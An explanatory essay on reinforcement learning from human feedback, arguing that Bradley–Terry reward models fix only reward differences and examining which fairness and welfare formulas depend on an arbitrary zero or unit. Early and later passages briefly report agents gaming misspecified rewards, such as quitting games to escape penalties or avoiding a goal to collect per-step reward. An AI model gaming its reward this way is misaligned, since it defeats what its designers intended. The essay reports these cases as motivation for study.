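# Whether learned preference rewards have a meaningful zero, and which fairness claims depend on it

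## How comparisons become reward scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, people read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers fit a statistical model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices. The reward model gives every response a number, its reward, and the developers then train a language model to produce responses with high rewards. Because the people choosing often want different things, some researchers fit a separate reward model for each group and combine the groups' rewards with a formula they hope is fair. Several of these formulas depend on which group is worse off, or on whether a group has enough. To apply them, researchers need both a ranking of responses and a reward scale on which zero, or at least the position of one group's zero relative to another's,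 is meaningful.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an agent learns by trial and error to collect it. Designers often write the wrong reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that left a game early to escape negative rewards, or collected intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task. To address this problem, two teams in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative feedback, such as a preference between two behaviours, instead of numerical rewards. Comparisons suit language particularly well because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

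### Fitting a reward to choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first tune a language model on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Next they collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally they generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In current practice this is one of several stages. Developers also run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, where the reward comes from the check rather than from anyone's preferences.

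*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes how OpenAI collected its comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses produced 36 pairwise comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

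With that much disagreement, a reward model has to predict the probability of a choice. Most reward models do so with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r(y) is the reward of response y. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. This function equals 50% when the two rewards are the same and approaches 100% as the first reward increases relative to the second.

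A medical question might have three candidate responses, a short one (y1), a medium-length one (y2) and a long one (y3), with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for a group of people, A. The rewards for y3 and y1 differ by 3, so a member of A prefers y3 to y1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%. The odds of that preference are e^3, or about 20 to 1, because the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds of preferring one to the other.

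Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them from the choices people made. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the data, developers compute a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice under the current rewards. If y3's reward is 3 higher than y1's, the penalty is 0.05 when the person chose y3 and 3.05 when they chose y1. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and it supervises only those differences. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

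### Training a model on the reward

In the last step the developers treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the language model before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over the responses the policy produces, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A larger coefficient β penalizes this divergence more heavily. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people compared, and because a policy trained on reward alone tends to repeat a few high-scoring answers.

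This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses to train a policy without a separate reward model. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives y1, y2 and y3 a third each, and β is 1. With Group A's rewards, the best policy produces them about 4%, 11% and 84% of the time. Raising β to 3 increases the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the shares become about 20%, 27% and 53%.

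Adding 10 to all three rewards does not change the policy, because every response's weight grows by the same factor and the rescaling divides that factor out. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result as two lemmas. If two reward functions differ only by a constant, even one that varies from prompt to prompt, they imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy.

A developer with one reward model can therefore put zero anywhere. OpenAI's team shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that other teams set the average reward to zero for each prompt to reduce variance. A reward of −1 means "worse than a typical contractor's answer" under the first convention and "worse than the average response in the data" under the second. Neither zero marks the point at which a person would be equally happy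 with no answer, but that doesn't matter when training one policy on one reward.

### Several groups, several reward models

Suppose a second group, B, ranks the three responses in the opposite order, with rewards of 2 for y1, 1.5 for y2 and 0 for y3. Its members prefer y1 to y3 with probability 88%, y1 to y2 with probability 62%, and y2 to y3 with probability 82%.

If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from A and B, y3 beats y1 in 54% of them, y2 beats y1 in 55%, and y3 beats y2 in 53%. A single reward model fitted to those figures places y3 about 0.2 above y1, which is far from both A's gap of 3 and B's gap of −2. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. They show that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores, the pooled reward ranks responses by their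 average win rate against the alternatives, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. In the example, the win rates are 53% for y3, 51% for y2 and 45% for y1. The developer has therefore applied a voting rule without choosing it, and perhaps without choosing whose preferences to count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labels pooled from an unrepresentative set of contractors produce an implicit aggregation rule, and that its result is not society's preference.

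Separate reward models preserve disagreement among annotators. Researchers typically cluster annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a reward model to each cluster. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a working system of this kind, in which a central server sends the policy's latest responses to every group. Each group scores the responses with its own local preference predictor and returns the rewards, and the server combines them before updating the policy.

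A developer who can recognise which groups a user belongs to may be able to serve different groups differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for doing this when users' accounts reveal their groups. They address the problem that groups overlap, and a user who belongs to several can still receive only one distribution of responses. Often, though, a single policy must serve everyone. Brodkey and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who estimate a reward for each stakeholder from labelled comparisons and then choose one collective policy to optimise a welfare objective.

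That last step needs a welfare function, a formula that combines the values a policy gives each group into one number to maximise. The simplest is the sum. In the running example the totals are 2 for y1, 2.5 for y2 and 3 for y3, so maximising the sum selects y3. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding utilities with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles obey expected-utility theory, that society's preferences also obey it and treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society's welfare function must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a change of scale.

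The sum does not depend on how the total is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of the values, is higher for the first response, by 4 to 3 if there are two people. Maximin, which maximises the value of the worst-off group, would select y2 in the running example, because the lower of its two rewards is 1 and every other response leaves some group at 0. All three calculations treat a reward of 2 as if it were worth the same to one group as to another.

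### Temperature and length

Whether numbers support such calculations depends on the kind of scale they are on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, so the first number is no longer twice the second. By contrast, a 60-centimetre shelf is twice as long as a 30-centimetre shelf whether they are measured in centimetres or inches.

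The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens distinguished interval scales from ratio scales in 1946. Both the zero and the unit are conventions on an interval scale, such as Celsius, but only the unit is a convention on a ratio scale, such as length. Penn State's *Interval and Ratio Levels* notes that zero degrees Fahrenheit and zero degrees Celsius are different temperatures, while zero metres and zero feet are the same distance. On either kind of scale, equal differences stay equal after a conversion. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 °C equals a rise from 20 to 30 °C, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit.

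An arbitrary zero on a scale doesn't prove that the quantity it measures lacks a real one. Zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, but temperature has a real zero, which is where the Kelvin scale starts. Objects at 60°C and 30°C are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one's temperature is about 10% higher. Reading a Celsius thermometer, however carefully, would not have located absolute zero, because that took further knowledge about what temperature is.

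Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero, as Celsius temperatures do. Their unit is less arbitrary, because the logistic formula ties it to how reliably people choose one option over another. If one option's reward is one unit higher than another's, the odds that people choose it are always about 2.7 to 1. The formula does not determine whether a unit of reward matters as much to a member of B as to a member of A.

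Two groups with separate reward models are like two rooms with thermometers whose makers chose their zeros independently. We can't tell from the readings which room is warmer, but we can tell that one has warmed by three degrees while the other has cooled by two. Similarly, moving from y1 to y3 raises A's reward by three and lowers B's by two.

### One set of choices, two tables

Here is the running example in full, with a second version of B's rewards in which every entry is higher by 3.

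| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Group B | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Group B, with 3 added | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |

In the original version B's reward for y3 minus its reward for y1 is 0 − 2, or −2. In the shifted version it is 3 − 5, which is −2 again. The same holds for the other two pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives identical probabilities:

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Group B, with 3 added |
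|---|---|---|---|
| y3 over y1 | 95% | 12% | 12% |
| y2 over y1 | 73% | 38% | 38% |
| y3 over y2 | 88% | 18% | 18% |

The match is exact before rounding, so collecting more comparisons would not help. Even a million choices from members of B would fit the shifted rewards as well as the original ones. Suppose the developer deploys y3. Under the original rewards, A gets 3 and B gets 0, so B looks badly served. Under the shifted rewards, both groups get 3. If the constant had been 4, B would have come out ahead. Because people's choices fit all these versions equally well, the choices alone cannot show whether B is worse off.

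## What preference data leave undetermined

Adding 3 to all of B's rewards left every choice probability unchanged. Adding any other constant would have done the same, for any group and any prompt. A short proof shows that two sets of rewards that give the same choice probabilities can differ only by a constant.

### One constant for each prompt and group

Take one group and one prompt x, and write r(x, y) for the group's reward for response y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose that another reward function, s, predicts exactly the same probability for every pair of responses to x. The logistic function always increases, so two different reward gaps never produce the same probability. The gaps must therefore match:

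s(x, y) − s(x, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Moving the terms around gives

s(x, y) − r(x, y) = s(x, y′) − r(x, y′)

This holds for every pair, so s exceeds r by the same amount, the offset c(x), for all responses to the prompt x. Conversely, adding any c(x) to r leaves every gap unchanged. Knowing all the choice probabilities therefore determines the group's rewards for x only up to an additive constant. With two groups and 1,000 prompts, there are 2,000 such constants, and a developer can set each one freely without contradicting any comparison.

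The proof assumes that comparisons connect all the responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, treat the data as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two that people have compared. If the lines connect all the points, directly or through other points, only one constant remains undetermined. If B's members compare y1 with y2 but never compare y3 with either, y3's reward can shift independently of the other two. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that in practice developers often have only half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in a single comparison. Without further assumptions, such data would leave a free constant for every pair. A reward model adds such an assumption by giving similar texts similar rewards.

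Preference data leave the zero undetermined even without the logistic curve. Fang and colleagues describe models that replace it with a Gaussian curve, allow ties, or record by how much one item won, and in all of them the outcome depends only on the difference between two scores. Rankings of many responses, such as those OpenAI's contractors produced, don't determine the zero either. In the usual model of rankings, the probability that a response with score r comes first is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability.

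People's choices may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a group that usually prefers y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with the most weight on the pairs compared most often. The misfit makes the gaps between scores less trustworthy, and the levels remain undetermined because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

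### Comparing answers to different prompts

Developers normally ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in that restriction. In their analysis, a reward model scores a numerical representation of a prompt and its response, so it can learn equally well from choices between answers to different prompts.

Choices between responses to different prompts remove most of the constants. Suppose B's members also judge two responses to a second prompt, z1 and z2, and their choices imply that z2's reward is one unit higher than z1's. The rewards could be 0 and 1, or 100 and 101. If B's members then choose between z1 and y3 and split evenly, the two must have the same reward. If y3's reward is set at 0, z1's is 0 and z2's is 1. In general, adding c(x) to the rewards for prompt x and c(x′) to those for prompt x′ leaves the probabilities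 of choices between their responses unchanged only if c(x) = c(x′). If 999 such comparisons connect 1,000 prompts in a chain, B has one undetermined constant instead of 1,000.

No number of further cross-prompt comparisons can determine that last constant. Adding 3 to all of B's rewards makes them 5, 4.5 and 3 for the original prompt and 3 and 4 for the new one, and z1 and y3 are still equal. Each comparison comes from one person, so both rewards in it include that person's constant. No comparison is between one of A's rewards and one of B's. Cross-prompt data can therefore show that B gets better answers to legal questions than to medical ones, but they can't show that B gets better answers than A.

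Even for a single annotator, the result of comparing answers to different prompts depends on how they interpret the question. A perfect answer to a trivial request might win if they judge how well each answer does its job, but lose if they judge how much they would value having it. Only the second judgement puts the prompts on a common scale of benefit. The data must also contain comparisons that link the prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code. A model trained on it will score every poem and every program, but the data don't support comparing a poem's score with a program's.

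### What a unit of reward measures

The size of the unit is a separate problem. A fuller version of the Bradley–Terry formula divides the reward difference by a temperature τ, which describes how erratically people choose:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ((r(y) − r(y′)) / τ)

Doubling both the rewards and the noise parameter τ leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, so preference data alone don't determine the scale of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a person puts on each of several reward functions, fixes the scale by making the weights sum to one. An ordinary reward model sets τ to 1, so the amount of noise in people's choices defines the unit of reward.

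Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each annotator perceives a response's reward plus a personal bias, and always picks the response that looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution is about 1.8, so one unit of reward is a little more than half a standard deviation of the disagreement among annotators.

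On this account, A's gap of 3 between y3 and y1 means that 95% of A's members prefer y3, so the gap measures consensus. Almost everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, so the reward gap would be large even though almost nobody would care much. Similarly, a group whose members choose consistently will have larger gaps than a group whose members feel just as strongly but choose more erratically. If A's temperature were 0.5 and B's were 1, A's underlying gap between y1 and y3 would be 1.5 and B's would be 2. B would then have more at stake in that choice, although A's learned gap is larger.

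Kaufmann and colleagues try to recover strength of preference from other signals. A single choice shows which response an annotator preferred but not by how much, and a model can always fit it better by widening the gap between the two rewards, in principle without limit. Their method therefore ranks comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator responded, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. On a dataset of language-model responses, agreement among four annotators was the most useful signal. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Annotators' reports of whether a preference was slight or clear added a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and response times worked poorly. The best signal was another measure of consensus, and a higher benchmark score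 does not establish that it tracks how much people care.

The method also uses a "virtual anchor" with a score of zero. These scores belong to pairs of responses, so a zero marks indifference between two responses. The anchor doesn't solve the offset problem because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the rewards themselves can still shift by a constant.

Comparisons may determine even less than this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward gap multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default that favours one option regardless of the rewards. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. With attention set to 1, A's log-odds of 3 for y3 over y1 could come from a reward gap of 3 and no default. They could equally come from a gap of −1 and a default of 4 in favour of long answers,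 and then y1 would serve A's members better. The gaps in the running example are correct only if such defaults are absent.

### Choices between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave economists a way to measure gaps without relying on errors. If a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average.

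Suppose a member of A can have either y2 for certain or a gamble that gives y3 with probability p and y1 otherwise. Her rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are 0, 1 and 3, so the gamble's average reward is 3p and she is indifferent when p is one third. Her answer shows that y2 lies a third of the way from y1 to y3, and it depends on the risks she will accept rather than on how erratically she chooses. A member of B would be indifferent between y2 and a gamble that gives y1 with probability 75% and y3 otherwise, which puts y2 three quarters of the way from y3 to y1.

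If 10 is added to each of A's rewards, the certain option is worth 11 and the gamble 10 + 3p, so she is still indifferent at one third. Every gamble gains 10 because its probabilities sum to one. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change her choices either. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a corresponding result for agents that act over many steps, showing that preferences between lotteries determine the total reward of each course of action up to a constant and a positive multiplier. Choices between gambles therefore determine the ratios between one person's reward differences, but not that person's zero or how one person's units of reward convert to another's.

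Those proportions matter when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0, while a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. Someone who always picks the better outcome would rank prize, safety and loss in the same order in both cases, so error-free comparisons of outcomes could not determine which action the agent should take. Skalse and colleagues point out the odd consequence that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. This happens only when the noise has exactly the assumed form, so that the size of the gap in reward can be inferred from the error rate.

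### Why ordinary training is unharmed

A developer who trains one policy on one reward model can ignore the offsets. In the formula for the best policy, the offset c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 cancels that factor.

Offsets also don't affect the ranking of imperfect policies, which matters because real training rarely reaches the best one. The training objective averages over prompts, so adding c(x) to the reward raises every policy's score by the average of c(x). This holds because users choose the prompts. If a policy could steer towards prompts with high offsets, it could raise its score by doing so.

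The unit does affect training. With β at 1, doubling A's rewards changes the probabilities the best policy gives y1, y2 and y3 from about 4%, 11% and 84% to about 0.2%, 2% and 98%. Doubling β as well restores the original probabilities. Since developers tune β anyway, an arbitrary unit causes little trouble in a single reward model.

Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity in the reward is harmless for a task if every reward function that fits the data perfectly gives the same answer. It is harmless for finding the best policy for B alone, since B's original and shifted rewards lead to the same policy. But it matters for deciding which group y3 serves worse, because the answer depends on B's offset. It therefore also matters for any welfare formula that needs that answer.

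### Agents that can stop early

Offsets can also cause problems when there is only one reward model and fairness is not at issue. Much early work on learning from preferences involved robots and video games, where an agent receives a reward at every step and people compare short clips of its behaviour. The same model describes how people choose, but it uses the total reward of each clip instead of the reward of a response.

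If two clips each last 20 steps, adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 40 to both totals. The choice probabilities stay the same, so people's comparisons of the clips can't distinguish the two rewards. But whole episodes can differ in length, and then the added constant can change what the agent does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates this with an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. If it can get there in 5 steps or wander for 100, the totals are −5 and −100, so it heads for the goal. With 2 added per step, the totals become 5 and 100, so it avoids the goal for as long as possible.

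Ending the episode is worth zero here, and the learned rewards can fall arbitrarily above or below that. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, includes a test for the resulting bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that happens to learn negative rewards everywhere ends the episode at once, so it does well in the −1 version but badly in the +1 version. If tested only on the −1 version, it could appear to have learned the task.

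One remedy is to take away the agent's control over episode length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed all variable-length episodes. When a simulated robot fell over, for example, it incurred a penalty and the episode continued. The paper's stated reason was that the end of an episode leaks information about the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that the missing constant may also partly explain the wider practice of fixing episode length.

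Another remedy is to have people compare fragments of behavior of different lengths. A constant added to every step's reward then no longer cancels, because it adds twice as much to a two-step fragment as to a one-step fragment. Skalse and colleagues show that enough of these comparisons, including some with an empty fragment whose total reward is zero, determine the reward of every possible step. The empty fragment fixes the zero, because choosing between it and a step amounts to judging whether the step is better than nothing. Comparisons between complete courses of action from the start still leave a constant in the total undetermined.

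*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* instead proposes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions come closer to the best available. Regret has a real zero, which is optimal behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward at each step changes which behaviour is optimal and so, on this assumption, what people choose. With unlimited data, a regret model recovers the right set of optimal policies, and in experiments with human and simulated preferences it needed fewer comparisons than the usual model. Its zero is only as reliable as the added assumption about how people judge clips.

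The problem affects an agent that receives a learned reward at each step and decides when the job is finished. A chatbot trained in the standard way avoids it because each response receives one reward, regardless of length.

### Where a network's levels come from

A trained reward model might output 2.7 for one response and −0.4 for another, although comparisons don't determine the overall level of its scores. Several features of the network's design and training set that level without any evidence about it.

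The level of a reward model's scores depends partly on the weights it starts training with. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a final layer that multiplies the language model's internal representation of a text by a list of weights, which are set at random before training. After each comparison, training adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference between the two texts' representations, so whatever the representations have in common cancels out. If the layer also adds a constant to every score, the comparisons don't change that constant, and it keeps its initial value unless some other part of training changes it. Two runs with different random starting weights can therefore predict the same choices but produce scores at different levels.

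Regularisation, a penalty on extreme values, also sets the level of the rewards. Fang and colleagues note that a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each score, guarantees a unique solution. For any set of gaps between scores, the sum of the squares is smallest when the scores average zero. In the running example, that would put A's rewards at −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67 and B's at 0.83, 0.33 and −1.17. Similarly, if a statistician starts with a prior belief about the rewards and all offsets fit the data equally well, the prior determines the offset.

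Sharing parameters across prompts also links their rewards. Suppose a reward model learns from medical answers that 100 extra words are worth one unit. It may then rate a 500-word legal answer 3 units above a 200-word medical answer, although nobody has compared the two. That difference comes from the assumption that length has the same value for every prompt. Using one network for several groups, with the group's identity as an input, links the groups' rewards in the same way. The relative position of group A's and group B's rewards then depends on the network's architecture and starting weights, and it will look as precise as any other output.

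### Centring

Preference data don't determine the level of the scores, so developers often choose it deliberately. Statisticians usually set one item's score to zero or make all the scores sum to zero. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to use the sum-to-zero rule because it minimises the variance of the estimates. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI set the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero, which gave the reinforcement-learning stage a convenient starting point.

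Hong and colleagues use centring to make reward models more robust. They attribute over-optimisation, in which a reward model fits its training data but misjudges unfamiliar text, to excessive variation in the size of the network's internal representations. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the model when the rewards in a training batch do not sum to zero, which restrains extreme scores. It outperformed plain Bradley–Terry training in all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar prompts with responses from familiar or unfamiliar language models. Accuracy on difficult preference judgements rose by more than 5%. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chatbots.

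These are good reasons to centre rewards, but none of them concerns what zero means. A test of whether a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt gives the same score if both rewards shift by the same amount, so it cannot detect a misplaced zero.

Centring does not measure how much a group likes the responses overall. B's members might prefer no answer to any of the three responses, or they might be delighted with all three. If the gaps between the responses are the same, B's choices are the same, and centring produces 0.83, 0.33 and −1.17 in both cases. Centring each group separately also gives every group the same average, so a group that all the available responses serve badly looks no worse off than any other.

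The result even depends on which responses are on the list. With three responses, the centred rewards for y2 are −0.33 for A and 0.33 for B, so A appears to be worse off under y2. Adding a fourth response that A strongly dislikes (−5 on A's original scale) and B finds tolerable (1 on B's) lowers A's average to −0.25 and B's to about 1.13. The centred rewards for y2 then become 1.25 for A and about 0.38 for B, so B now appears to be worse off under y2, although neither group has changed its opinion of it.

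## Which welfare formulas survive a change of scale

Economists faced the problem of free offsets long before reward models existed. They wanted to combine many people's utilities into a judgement about society, but a person's choices don't determine the zero of that person's utility. In the 1970s Amartya Sen and others developed a test that checks whether a formula still ranks the options in the same order after any change to the numbers that preserves the known facts about people's welfare. If adding 3 to B's rewards reverses a ranking, and we have no factual reason to prefer either version of B's rewards, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

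### Admissible transformations

In measurement theory, an admissible transformation replaces the numbers on a scale with others that carry the same information. Stevens's types of scale differ in the transformations they allow. An interval scale allows adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, while a ratio scale allows only the multiplication. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, allows any change that keeps the order. A count, such as the number of pages in a book, allows no change.

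In the sense that Krantz and colleagues made standard in 1971, a statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. The claim that one Celsius temperature is twice another is not meaningful in this sense.

With several people, it also matters whether a change to one person's numbers must be applied to everyone else's. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) work through the possibilities in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. The change replaces a person's value v for an option with a + b × v, where a is an offset and b is a positive change of unit. The more of a and b that people must share, the more statements about them keep their truth value.

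| Permitted changes | A statement from the running example that becomes meaningful |
|---|---|
| Separate offsets, separate units | For A, y2 lies a third of the way from y1 to y3 |
| Separate offsets, one shared unit | Replacing y1 with y3 gains A more than it costs B |
| One shared offset, one shared unit | Under y3, B is worse off than A |
| No offsets, separate units | B's value under y1 is a third higher than under y2 |
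| No offsets, one shared unit | A's value under y3 is twice B's value under y2 |

If two groups' rewards share a unit, their gains and losses can be compared (unit comparability). If they also share an offset, their reward levels can be compared too (level comparability). Preference data support a comparison of group A's gain with group B's loss only if a unit of reward is worth the same to both groups. Otherwise, the data support only statements about one group at a time.

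### Six formulas and four changes

*Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) compares a formula that fails the test to someone who will run a certain distance when it is given in miles but not in kilometres. The table below applies the test to six kinds of formula. "Same" means the change never alters the ranking of options, and "can change" means it does for some values. The entries for the Nash product and the power family assume no value is negative.

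| Formula | Separate offsets | One common offset | Separate rescaling | Common rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Maximin and leximin | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| Nash product | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |
| Power (isoelastic) family | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Exponential (Kolm–Pollak) family | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
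| Rank-weighted sum | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |

In the running example, A's rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are 0, 1 and 3, and B's are 2, 1.5 and 0. The value of a policy that mixes the responses is the average of their rewards, so adding a constant to A's rewards adds the same constant to A's value for every policy.

Offsets never change how the sum ranks the options, because they add the same amount to every option's total. With 3 added to B's rewards, the totals of 2, 2.5 and 3 become 5, 5.5 and 6, and y3 still wins. Rescaling all rewards by the same positive factor multiplies every total by that factor, so the ranking stays the same. Rescaling each group's rewards by a different factor gives one group more weight, which can change the ranking. For example, if B's original rewards are tripled, the totals become 6, 5.5 and 3, and y1 wins.

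Maximin ranks options by their lowest value. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next lowest value, and so on up. Both depend only on the order of all the values, which a common offset or a common rescaling preserves. Adding 3 to B's rewards alone changes that order and moves maximin's choice from y2 to y3. If the developer then divides B's shifted rewards by 10, they become 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3, and the choice moves back to y2.

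The Nash product behaves in nearly the opposite way. Multiplying B's rewards by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the ranking stays the same and the groups don't need to share a unit. But offsets can change the ranking. The products for the three responses are 0, 1.5 and 0, which favours y2, while adding 10 to both groups' rewards makes them 120, 126.5 and 130, which favours y3. Separate offsets for each group can also change the ranking, since they include common offsets as a special case.

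The power family, also called the isoelastic or Atkinson family, sums v^(1−γ)/(1−γ) over the groups. A larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. When γ is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of v instead and ranks options as the Nash product does, so the table's entries are for other positive values of γ. When γ is 1/2, each term is twice the square root of v, and y2 wins. Common rescaling multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Separate rescaling multiplies the terms by different factors, which can change the ranking. Quadrupling A's rewards makes y3 win, as does adding 10 to both groups' rewards.

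In the exponential family, each group contributes −e^(−λv), where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours the worse off. Adding the same offset to both groups' rewards multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. With λ at 1, the formula selects y2. Adding 3 to B's rewards alone multiplies B's terms by e^−3, or about 0.05, which gives B very little weight, and the formula selects y3. Dividing both groups' rewards by 10 also selects y3, because the curve is nearly straight over such a short range and the formula behaves like the sum. Dividing only A's rewards by 20 selects y1.

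Rank-weighted sums multiply each group's value by a weight that depends on the group's rank, with the largest weight for the worst off. Equal weights would give the ordinary sum. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are 2, 3.5 and 3, so y2 wins. Adding 10 to both groups' rewards adds 30 to every total, and multiplying both groups' rewards by the same positive factor multiplies every total by that factor, so y2 still wins. Adding 3 to B's rewards alone changes the totals to 5, 6.5 and 9, and quadrupling A's rewards alone changes them to 2, 7 and 12. In both cases y3 wins.

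### A shared zero and an absolute zero

With two groups and one prompt, there are two unknown offsets. The sum requires neither. Maximin requires only knowing how far B's zero lies above or below A's, because shifting both zeros by the same amount doesn't change which group is worse off. The Nash product requires knowing the position of each zero. For n groups, the sum requires none of these facts, maximin requires n − 1 and the Nash product requires n.

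The Nash product requires more because it compares proportional changes. Going from y2 to y3 triples A's reward and reduces B's to zero, so the product falls to zero. With 10 added to both rewards, A rises from 11 to 13, or by 18%, and B falls from 11.5 to 10, or by 13%, so the product rises. In general, adding c to both values turns the product ab into ab + c(a + b) + c². For large c, the middle term, which is c times the sum, determines the ranking. In the running example, the product ranks y3 above y2 once c exceeds 3. A developer who adds a large enough constant to everybody's rewards is therefore maximising the sum, even if the code uses the Nash product.

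John Nash's original 1950 formula multiplies together people's gains over a status quo. Adding a constant to one person's rewards shifts the status quo and the alternatives equally for that person, so the gains don't change. But the formula requires a justified choice of status quo.

Putting zero at the worst available option guarantees that no value is negative, but it can let an option that nobody would choose change the decision. Nebel gives an example using the power formula with γ equal to 1/2. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a policymaker can either benefit each of them by 1 or benefit Bob alone by 3. With zero at the worst outcome on offer, the choice is between (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the formula favours helping both. If a third option is added that would make each of them worse off by 100, zero moves down to that outcome. The original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103),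 and the formula favours helping only Bob.

### What each kind of comparison permits

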